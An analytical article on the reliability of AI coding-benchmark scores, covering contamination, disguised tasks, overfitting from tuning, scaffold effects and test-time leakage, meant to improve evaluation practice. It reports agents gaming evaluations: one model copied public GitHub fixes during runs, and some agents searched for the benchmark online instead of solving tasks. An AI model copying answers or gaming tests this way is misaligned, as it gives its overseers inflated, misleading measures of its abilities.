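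The choice of tasks can also widen the gap. Nebius, which makes SWE-rebench, filters tasks for difficulty, quality and reproducibility. If the difficulty filter removes easy tasks, scores will be lower than on SWE-bench Verified, which contains many quick fixes.

Larger collections allow new tasks to be matched more closely to old ones. *SWE-rebench V2* describes more than 32,000 tasks from over 3,600 repositories in 20 languages. A researcher could pair each SWE-bench Verified task with a recent Python task that has a similar patch size, description length and estimated completion time, and have people screen the selected tasks by OpenAI's rules. This would remove the most obvious differences between the two sets, although two fixes of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

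### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

New tasks become old, and then companies may train on them. A private task can stay useful for longer. Deng and colleagues therefore divided SWE-Bench Pro into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | Could a model have trained on the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Yes, if the company ignored the licence or used a copy |
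| Held-out | 858 | Other open-source projects with copyleft licences | Yes, for the same reasons |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from start-up companies | Very unlikely |

The licences were chosen to discourage companies from training on the public and held-out projects. The held-out tasks are further protected because their descriptions, requirements and test lists are secret, but their fixes are in public repositories, like those of the public tasks. A higher score on the public part than on the held-out part would therefore suggest tuning or training on the benchmark's own files. It wouldn't show how much models gain from ordinary copies of the fixes, because the fixes for both parts are public.

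The commercial part is better for detecting whether a model has seen the fixes. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. GPT-5 resolved about 23% and about 15%, respectively. With 276 commercial tasks, the margin of error for each gap is about 5 points, so the gap for Claude Opus 4.1 could be due to chance, but the gap for GPT-5 probably isn't.

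Even a real gap between public and private scores could have causes other than contamination. A start-up's code follows conventions that no public project shares, and its tasks may be harder. Test-time leakage could also raise the public scores, because the software images for those tasks once contained future commits, whereas a model can't look up a commercial fix during the evaluation.

These scores are from models that failed most of the tasks. The current figures cover only the public part, where Dan and colleagues report scores between 87.2% and 99.4% for eleven systems on the repaired version. The paper gives no scores for the same systems on the commercial tasks, so it is unclear whether their high scores extend to code that no model has seen.

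Such a comparison would now be harder to interpret, because the repairs covered only the public tasks. Suppose that 30% of the held-out tasks are broken, which is OpenAI's estimate for the public tasks before the repairs. A model that solves 99% of sound tasks and 20% of broken ones would score about 75% on the held-out tasks and 99% on a fully repaired public set. The broken tasks alone would cause this 24-point gap.

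### Other private benchmarks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks whose fixes are not public, taken from production code that the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks include work on billing, taxes and moving customers to new systems. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold had the best result, 38.8%. It resolved 99.1% of the repaired public part of SWE-Bench Pro with the same scaffold.

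That 60-point difference isn't a reliable measure of contamination, because the tasks require knowledge of a company's own rules and many probably involve more work than a typical GitHub issue. There are also only ten tasks. Specific Labs scored 640 runs across eight systems, which gives a good estimate of how each system does on these tasks but a poor one of how it would do on others.

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote new change requests for public code, along with their own solutions. No developer had merged these solutions, so a model can't have learned them from the project's history. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 87 projects; 24 of the tasks are public and 76 are held out. The median solution changes 471 lines.

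On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%. Fable 5.1 is therefore 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra, whereas it is 2 points ahead on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Fable 5.1 may have gained more from exposure to SWE-Bench Pro, but task selection and scoring could also explain the difference. Pigott chose the final tasks because current frontier models found them difficult, so any model used in that selection would tend to score low on the tasks that remained. ExpertCrowd-SWE also gives partial credit, unlike SWE-Bench Pro.

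The division into 24 public and 76 private tasks could allow a much cleaner test in future, because all 100 come from the same process. If the public ones are a fair sample, new models should do about equally well on both groups until companies train on the published tasks or tune against them. But the groups are so small that, for a model that solves half the tasks, the difference between its two scores would have a margin of error of about 23 points under all-or-nothing scoring. A builder planning such a comparison would need several hundred tasks in each group, assigned at random.

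### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults. Most of what is known about the faults in SWE-bench Verified comes from researchers who downloaded the tasks, reran old patches and read the tests. Nobody outside the team that built SWE-Bench Pro can do this for its held-out and commercial tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether a low score on them is due to unfair tests.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A private benchmark could publish its audit results and the second score, but listing its hidden requirements would reveal much of the test.

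The builders could instead give outside engineers access under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish the share of faulty tasks. They could also publish a random sample of tasks, or release tasks after replacing them. As another safeguard, almost half of ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks come with extra patches whose correct grade is known, including alternative solutions and deliberately lazy ones, and the grader has to classify all of them correctly. Pigott could report such results for the private tasks without revealing the tasks.

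Private tasks are also not completely secret. To test a closed model, a benchmark's operator normally has to send the task description and parts of the code to the company that runs the model. The company may promise not to train on this material, but outsiders can't verify that it keeps the promise. The hidden tests and the gold patch are safer because the grading software can run them without showing them to the model.

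### Disguising the old tasks

Chen and colleagues' method, Schrödinger's Repository (September 2026), disguises the tasks of SWE-bench Verified instead of finding different ones. The bug, the correct behaviour and the hidden tests stay the same, which removes most of the matching problem. The method has four levels and generates a new disguise from a random number for each evaluation, so a company can't simply train on a fixed altered copy.

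To reword an issue, a language model paraphrases the description, reorders the information and removes details that don't affect the task. Another model checks for missing requirements and has them restored.

**Renamed paths and symbols.** Software shows the agent invented names for the project's files, modules, classes, functions and variables, and converts the agent's commands back to the real names, without changing the files themselves. Python's own names and those of outside libraries stay the same. The software splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` may become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too.

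Reordering a file moves its functions, classes and methods to different positions within it. The software first determines which definitions must come before others, then picks a random order that keeps those definitions in the required order.

**Rewritten code.** An AI agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves in the same way, including the bug.

When the agent finishes, the software turns the differences between the original snapshot and the final repository into an ordinary patch and runs the usual hidden tests.

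Disguising a task could fix the bug by accident or break something else. For the reordered and rewritten versions, Chen and colleagues run the tests before the agent starts and keep a version only if all the pass-to-pass tests still pass and all the fail-to-pass tests still fail. Renaming can't remove the bug, because the real code is unchanged, but the translator could confuse the agent, so the translator converts back only names it has shown the agent. An engineer reads every reworded issue. Reviewers inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that the disguised task was the same problem with equivalent information.

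These checks are good evidence that the bug is still there, but weaker evidence that it is equally hard to find. A programmer who had never seen Django could guess that a `QuerySet` holds the results of a database query, whereas the new name, `LedgerSuite`, suggests something to do with accounts. Renaming therefore removes useful information as well as familiar cues, and would probably slow down a person with no memory of the project.

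The other two changes to the code could make the bug easier to find. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered and rewrote only files or passages that the gold patch touches. If the rewritten code looks odd beside its surroundings, an agent could take that as a hint.

### How the disguises affected scores

Chen and colleagues tested four models with mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold. They made three disguises of each task and averaged the results:

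| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four changes together, scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. The largest fall, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues, to save money, ran this model only on the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest signs of leakage in their recall experiment. We would expect a larger fall on those tasks if memory matters, but we can't check this without the model's results on the other 200.

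Renaming had by far the largest effect, and it accounts for DeepSeek V4 Flash's entire drop in score. Rewording the issue made no difference to two models and lowered the third's score by 2 points. This doesn't rule out that the models remember the issues, because an agent can still recognize the project from a folder called `django/db/models`.

The disguises also made the agents take more actions and read more text. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 46 actions per task to 100 and used about three and a half times as much input text. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions went into searching, reading and trying out code, and comparatively few into editing and testing.

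In django-11999, Django overwrites a method that the user has defined. With the original names, the agent found the right file at once by searching for the method's name, and it finished in 37 actions. It needed 217 actions to produce the same patch when the names were disguised. The limit was 250, so some agents may have failed harder tasks only because they ran out of actions.

### The control on newer tasks

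Scores on SWE-bench Verified may have fallen because the changes removed familiar cues, or because they made the tasks harder for any model. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model can't have memorized these fixes, so any fall in its score would have to come from added difficulty.

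GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.27% of the new tasks in their original form and 17.27% in disguise. The argument then rests on a difference of differences, which subtracts the change on the new tasks from the change on the old ones:

| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| New tasks (110) | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0 points |
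| Difference of differences | | | −11.2 points |

This design is better than comparing old and new tasks directly. The new tasks are much harder, with a score 30 points lower, but this difference cancels out because it affects both the original and the disguised versions. The design does require that the disguise lower the score of a model with no memory of the tasks by the same amount on old and new tasks.

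The control is too small to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the disguises don't make tasks harder to solve. It has 110 tasks, so a score of 17.27% means 19 were solved. Agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so some results will change by chance even without a disguise. If 10% of the tasks change in this way, the net change has a margin of error of about 6 points. The disguise could therefore have lowered the true success rate by several points without lowering the measured score.

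In percentage points, an undetected effect of that size would still leave part of the 11.2-point fall unexplained. But disguising tasks can only make a model fail those it would otherwise have solved, so perhaps the fall should be measured as a share of those. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. If added difficulty caused the same proportional loss on the new tasks, the model would lose only 4 or 5 of its 19 successes, which random variation could easily mask. By this measure, the control can't rule out that added difficulty caused the whole fall.

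The number of actions the agent took is more informative than its success rate, because it depends on all 110 tasks and not just the 19 successes. The disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's number of actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, so it probably kept the model from using information it had learned about the old tasks.

That knowledge may have been about the project rather than the fix. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 famous projects, whereas SWE-rebench draws on many less familiar ones. A model that knows Django's file layout loses that advantage when the names change, even if it has never seen the fix. Chen and colleagues observe that the extra effort on the new tasks was greater in old and widely used projects. As with the probes, general knowledge of a library is a legitimate skill, so if a score falls because the model can no longer use that knowledge,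 the fall doesn't show that the original score was inflated.

Their results on SWE-QA, a set of questions about code, are similar. The 144 questions they used concern three projects outside SWE-bench and have no fix that a model could remember. GPT-5.4-mini's average score still fell from 70.35 to 65.71 when they disguised the code, mostly because of the renaming. Either the model knew these projects too, or unfamiliar names make code harder to understand. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only half a point but needed 43% more actions.

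### A stronger control

Taking the new tasks from the same projects as the old ones would improve these comparisons most. Disguising a Matplotlib task keeps a model from using what it knows about Matplotlib whether the issue is from 2019 or 2026, but the model could have memorized only the older fix. SWE-bench-Live already has 216 tasks from the original SWE-bench projects, though many now predate the latest models' training cutoffs and none come from Django. Researchers could also match the old and new tasks by patch size and by how much of the project's code an agent has to search.

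The control also needs more successes. If 10% of tasks change result by chance, reducing the margin of error to 2 percentage points would take about 960 tasks with one run each, or fewer tasks with several runs each. Using tasks that the model solves about as often as those in SWE-bench Verified would help, because the choice between measuring the loss in percentage points and as a share of successes would then matter less. The control should include all the models, since a disguise that doesn't lower one model's score may lower another's.

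A researcher could compare two sets of replacement names to test whether scores fall because the new names describe the code less well. One set could use informative synonyms, such as `SearchResults` for `QuerySet`, and the other could use misleading names, such as `LedgerSuite`. Both hide the familiar name, so if scores fell only with the misleading names, the loss of meaning would explain the drop better than the loss of a memorized name.

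The best control would assign exposure at random. A researcher could take an open model and a few hundred new tasks, train the model further on the fixes for a randomly chosen half, and then test it on all the tasks with and without the disguise. The two halves would differ only by chance and by exposure. The gap between their scores on the original tasks would show how much exposure helps, and the gap on the disguised tasks would show how much of that help remains. Training on a short list of fixes differs from training on trillions of words that include them, so the researcher would also have to vary the number of copies of each fix and measure how much the result changes.

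## Overfitting by repeated tuning on the same tasks

Overfitting can raise a score even if the model has never seen any of the fixes. Developers can cause it by choosing prompts, scaffolds or checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) based on their scores on the public tasks, or by training a model on thousands of other tasks in the benchmark's format.

### Choosing the best of many variants

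Suppose a team builds 20 variants of an agent, each with a true resolve rate of 70% on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. On 500 tasks, each variant's score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If the variants' errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would average almost 74%, which is 1.87 standard errors, or nearly 4 points, above the true rate.

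The real effect is smaller because all the variants attempt the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together. Choosing the highest score adds inflation only from luck that differs between variants, which depends on how often their results disagree. If any two variants get different results on a share *d* of the *n* tasks, each variant's own luck has a standard deviation of √(*d* / (2*n*)), which is 1 percentage point for 500 tasks and 10% disagreement.

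| Equally good variants tried | Average gain if errors are independent | Average gain if any two variants disagree on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

Results from Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that the last column is realistic. They ran each of seven models five times on SWE-bench Verified, and their standard errors imply that a typical model's score varies by about 1.1 points from run to run. A team that ran such a model 20 times and published the best run would gain about 2 points without changing anything.

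*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures the effect on real leaderboard entries. The researchers randomly split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into two halves, picked the top entry on one half, and looked up its score on the other. Across 200 such splits, the top entry scored an average of 1.96 points higher on the half used to pick it. The researchers estimated this bias from 2,000 random resamples of that half's tasks. Subtracting the estimate reduced the average error to 0.18 points.

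This correction requires the results of every candidate. A public leaderboard shows only the variants that teams submitted, so outsiders can't correct for the ones teams tried and dropped. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines this earlier stage, when a developer tunes a system and reports the score of the winning variant. Across 11 open-weight models, the reported scores were consistently too high.

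A gain of 2 points matters near the top of SWE-bench Verified. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the two leading entries each resolve 396 tasks, and six more are within 14 tasks (2.8 points) of them. The paper found no statistically significant difference between the entries in any of the 29 leading pairs it compared.

Years of reuse have distorted many machine-learning benchmarks less than theory would predict. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that this is because successful methods can be described briefly, and a short description has little room for the quirks of one set of test examples. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, using a validation set to compare attempts. A separate language model then summarised each method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt it from the summary without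 access to the validation set. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals.

Bertran and colleagues also deliberately induced overfitting by giving agents access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. This advantage disappeared when fresh agents rebuilt the models from short summaries.

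A coding agent's developers could try the same test by having someone rebuild their scaffold from a description a few sentences long. If the copy scores much lower, the original's score may depend on details that fit only the benchmark. But most of the validation sets in these experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and chance affects scores more when there are only 500 tasks.

### Training on tasks in the same format

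Researchers have built large collections of tasks in SWE-bench's format for training models. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects real pull requests much as SWE-bench's builders did. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with working projects, adds bugs that make existing tests fail, and uses a language model to write an issue for each bug. SWE-rebench, which also supplies new test tasks, is available for training too.

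| Training set | Tasks | Source | SWE-bench's 12 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Pull requests from 11 Python projects | Excluded |
| SWE-smith | About 50,000 | Mostly artificial bugs in 128 Python projects | Excluded |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | Pull requests from 3,468 Python projects | No exclusion in the main list of filters |

Excluding the 12 projects keeps their fixes out of these training tasks, but the tasks can still resemble the benchmark closely. SWE-smith gave the language model a randomly chosen description from SWE-bench Verified and instructed it to imitate the style. The SWE-rebench collection poses a more direct risk because it includes the 294 tasks of the first SWE-rebench benchmark, so a model trained on the whole collection has also trained on that benchmark.

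The usual training method is to have a stronger model attempt the tasks, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train a smaller model to imitate those attempts. Pan and colleagues used 491 successful attempts to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Yang and colleagues used 5,016 attempts to raise a similar model's score to 40.2%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a rise from 22.0% to 64.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

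To see whether such gains carry over to other languages, Yang and colleagues created SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages other than Python:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, before training | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| The same model, after training on SWE-smith | 40.2% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% | 43% |

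Training added 33 points in Python and 2 points in the other languages, and the 2-point gain is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points. Yang and colleagues read some of the attempts and found that the trained model sometimes wrote Python-like code in files written in another language.

This result doesn't prove that the model overfitted to the 500 Python tasks, because it had trained only on Python and tasks in Ruby or Rust aren't a fair test of what it learned. But its score on SWE-bench Verified would have badly misled anyone who used it to choose a model for Java.

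Training on the same project can also raise a model's score, even when the training data doesn't include the fix. Yang and colleagues took a snapshot of SymPy from just before 2022, created artificial bugs in it, and trained models on 700 successful repairs. They then tested the models on 22 SymPy tasks from 2022 or later. Their 32B model, already trained on SWE-smith, rose from 33.3% to 42.4% and did only slightly worse on other projects. The gain is just two tasks, but a smaller model improved by a similar amount. This specialisation is useful to a team that works on SymPy, but on a benchmark where a few projects supply most of the tasks, it could raise the total score much more than the model's success on software in general.

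### Learning the skill and learning the format

Training on these tasks partly teaches a model how to operate the scaffold, which can help it resolve more tasks without understanding code any better. Before training, the largest model in Pan and colleagues' study repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Training reduced such loops in all but one of their comparisons, and the models also submitted fewer empty patches.

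However, loops may be a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause of failure. Yang and colleagues changed their scaffold to warn the model when it repeated itself and, if necessary, make it choose another action. The model then repeated itself less, but its score fell from 40.2% to 38.4%. The reduction in loops alone therefore can't explain the gains from training.

The format of the training tasks also affects how a model approaches a task. Yang and colleagues trained one model on ordinary issues and another on descriptions that included a test that is normally hidden. The first model tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of the 500 Verified tasks, and the second in only 127. Seeing the tests in training had taught the second model to skip reproducing the bug, a step it needed when the tests were hidden.

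A researcher can test whether a model has gained skill or only adapted to the format by changing the format and keeping the programming work the same. The trained model could run in a different scaffold, or receive the request as a short chat message. If most of its gain from training remains, it has probably learned something about fixing bugs.

Broader training may help a model generalize to other benchmarks. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) compares models trained on SWE-smith attempts. Some of the models had first learned to fix bugs through a fixed sequence of steps, and these models did better on SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Multilingual, especially when they had trained on few SWE-smith attempts.

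### How much the scaffold changes the score

Tuning a scaffold on the benchmark could change the ranking if the scaffold has a large effect on scores, as early scaffolds did. Yang and colleagues collected results for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified that range from 23.0% with SWE-agent to 38.8% with Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed sequence of steps.

Dan and colleagues tested the effect by running three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, lets the model type commands and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

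| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

They then calculated how much of the variance in individual outcomes (solved or failed) each factor explains. The task explains 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold 0.36%. They call the remaining 65% task-by-run variation.

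These percentages describe single attempts, so they understate the differences between scores. The 2.65% for the model corresponds to average scores between 88.5% and 97.1%, and the 0.29% for the scaffold corresponds to averages between 92.2% and 95.2%. Averaging over 642 tasks largely cancels out luck on individual tasks but preserves consistent differences between models.

A gap of 1 or 2 points between strong systems is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Each score in the table has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points, and switching scaffolds changed Kimi K3's score by 1.7 points. The scaffold can matter much more for a weaker model. With mini-swe-agent, Inkling came tenth of the eleven systems in the paper's main comparison, but its score with Pi would have put it last.

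Some of the remaining 65% may come from the scaffolds rather than chance. Each combination attempted each task only once, so a scaffold that reliably helps with some tasks and hurts with others looks the same as random variation. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It would take repeated runs to tell how many of these differences came from the scaffolds.

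Dan and colleagues also didn't measure overfitting, because they compared existing scaffolds without tuning any of them on the benchmark. Their results therefore can't show how much tuning would add or whether the gain would carry over to new tasks. Two of the three models also scored close to 100%, so a scaffold could improve their scores very little.

### What to hold out

Tuning does not compromise a final test if the developers never see the test tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued early for such held-out sets in agent benchmarks. They consider overfitting more serious than contamination because developers can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent. In the extreme case, an agent could look up a stored answer to every public task.

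Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP's developers had written separate procedures for the kinds of task in WebArena. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This works until the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on other sites. Kapoor and colleagues note that writing such procedures was reasonable given the developers' goal of solving a known set of tasks. But the score of 35.8% is little evidence of how the agent would do elsewhere on the web.

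Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the public ones. They reviewed 17 benchmarks by this standard:

| What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples that differ from the public ones | 3 of 6 |
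| Any task in one domain | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

This count is generous, since it includes benchmarks whose builders had only announced a held-out set. Kapoor and colleagues put resolving GitHub issues in the second row. By this standard, a random half of SWE-bench Verified would be a poor held-out set, because both halves would contain many Django tasks and a prompt full of advice about Django would raise the score on both. Holding out whole projects would reveal this kind of overfitting, and holding out whole languages would reveal tools that work only with Python.

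Testing on held-out projects may not reveal a shortcut that works on every task in the benchmark. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes this problem in systems that revise their own scaffold using benchmark scores. Coding benchmarks have such shortcuts too. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used tells the model that somebody has already made all the necessary changes to the tests, and to make only minimal changes to other files. This is good advice for any SWE-bench task, but maintainers often want a new test along with a fix. Only a different kind of task, such as one that asks for tests, would show whether the agent can write them.

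### Checking for overfitting

A held-out set stops being independent if developers keep checking their scores on it. Its operator can limit this by telling them only whether a new variant beats the best one so far. Bertran and colleagues tested this one-bit feedback and found that their agents did at least as well with it as with full scores.

They also derived a limit on how far the score of each new best model can be from its true value. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, with 95% confidence. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so with 500 tasks it would be about 7.5 and 15 points. Actual errors should usually be much smaller, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that closely ranked models are in the right order.

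Developers can also compare how tuning changes scores on public and held-out tasks. Suppose a new prompt adds 6 points on 500 public tasks and 2 points on 500 held-out ones. If it changes the result on 10% of the tasks in each set, the 4-point difference between the gains has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. A single comparison of this size would therefore miss most realistic cases of overfitting. Repeated runs would reduce the part of the error that comes from random variation between runs.

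Outsiders who can't see how a team tuned its system can check whether the system's rank changes between similar benchmarks. A system that falls well behind its rivals on a less familiar benchmark may have been overfitted to the popular one. But small reversals are common. Llama 3.3 70B was 2.1 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick on SWE-bench Verified and 1.0 point behind on Badertdinov and colleagues' new tasks. Variation between runs alone gives the second gap a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the reversal isn't evidence of overfitting.

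Larger changes in the gap between two models are more informative. The model that Yang and colleagues trained on SWE-smith was 18 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and almost 35 points behind on SWE-bench Multilingual. The explanation is easy to find here because they published their training data. For a closed model, the same pattern could come from training on similar tasks, tuning on the benchmark, contamination or a real weakness in languages other than Python.

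## Running the test and reporting the score

A careful tester can prevent most test-time leakage, because it happens during the run, but can't undo contamination or tuning, which happen before the evaluation begins.

### Keeping the fix out of reach

The builder has to delete any commits made after the snapshot from the software image and check that the commit with the gold patch is gone. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published advice on evaluations in late 2025 that also recommends deleting any other files that reveal the solution.

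Network access should depend on the phase of the run. Under Dan and colleagues' protocol for SWE-Bench Pro V2, the container has normal access during set-up but can reach only the model's address while the model works. Normal access returns for grading because 32 tasks download packages during their tests. The tester must also switch off any web search that runs outside the container, since the container's restrictions don't affect it.

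With network access, one frontier model copied public solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. It still solved 237 of them after Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, which shows that a model may copy a fix even when it could have solved the task itself. It failed the other 114, which are 15.6% of the 731 tasks, so copying may have raised its score by up to 16 points.

Some of the 114 may have failed by chance, since results vary between runs. A separate repair of the same benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, suggests that chance plays a small part. Dan and colleagues report that when its builders blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction.

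*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* blocked a list of websites. Allowing only one address is safer, because nobody can list every site that holds a copy of a fix. But it prevents legitimate uses of the network, and in CAISI's evaluations the most common of these was installing software packages. CAISI still decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. For an offline run, the builder has to include the necessary packages in the image and should tell the model that it has no network access.

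A benchmark's documentation should specify settings such as internet access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned from other testers' published logs that they ran it without. It relied on the logs because it found no clear setting in the benchmark's documentation.

### Grading the patch

While a model works, it may install packages or change tools in its container. A developer who applied the model's patch wouldn't get those changes. Dan and colleagues therefore save the model's code changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the task's image, and run the hidden tests there. If the result differs from the one in the model's own container, they grade the patch in two more fresh containers and take the majority result.

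The tester also needs a rule for unfinished runs. Dan and colleagues give each task 50 minutes and grade whatever patch exists at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those patches still passed. Under this rule it scored 94.9% (609 of 642 tasks). It would have scored 84.7% if every unfinished run had counted as a failure, and 96.8% if the 13 unfinished runs that failed had been left out. *Coding Agents Have Converged* recommends choosing the rule before the run and publishing the number of missing results.

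### Reviewing the logs

Any set of restrictions may be incomplete, so someone should check what the models did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks and had language models help inspect the logs. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a review of all 2,912 attempts by 14 models. The reviewers found violations in eight attempts and set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points and changed no ranks. A random check of 5% of the attempts would have had about a 66% chance of missing all eight.

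CAISI uses language models to make full reviews practical. These model reviewers became more reliable when they were told the intended solution and whether the attempt had passed, and were given examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the flags and refine the criteria. It also combines the judgements of several reviewers. Clear rules in the task's instructions help reviewers tell a violation from a reasonable choice.

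### The scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues ran eleven systems under this protocol, with these results:

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 95% interval | Hard split, 51 tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8 | 98.0% | 89.7–99.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6 | 92.2% | 81.5–96.9 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 96.0–98.5 | 88.2% | 76.6–94.5 |
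| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0 | 90.2% | 79.0–95.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 93.8–97.0 | 84.3% | 72.0–91.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 93.6–96.8 | 82.4% | 69.7–90.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3 | 58.8% | 45.2–71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9 | 88.2% | 76.6–94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 90.1–94.2 | 86.3% | 74.3–93.2 |
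| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 87.3–92.0 | 56.9% | 43.3–69.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6 | 52.9% | 39.5–65.9 |

The intervals for all 642 tasks are Wilson intervals, which remain accurate when a score is close to 100%. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the formula is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The paper gives no intervals for the Hard split, so the last column applies the same formula to its scores.

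A task qualified for the Hard split if at least two of five model families failed it. This gave 54 candidates, and experts removed three, leaving 51. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well on the other 591 tasks, where Astra solved 576 and Gemini 579, but on the Hard split Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. Selecting tasks this way puts the models that failed them at a disadvantage. Dan and colleagues also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after the selection, so some of these tasks may no longer be especially hard.

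Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't rule out memorization, since the fixes were public before the models came out. Nobody knows how much of the 99.4% score depends on memory. The models, tasks and testing conditions have all changed since the old top score of 80.3%, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure progress.

### How to read a score of 80.3%

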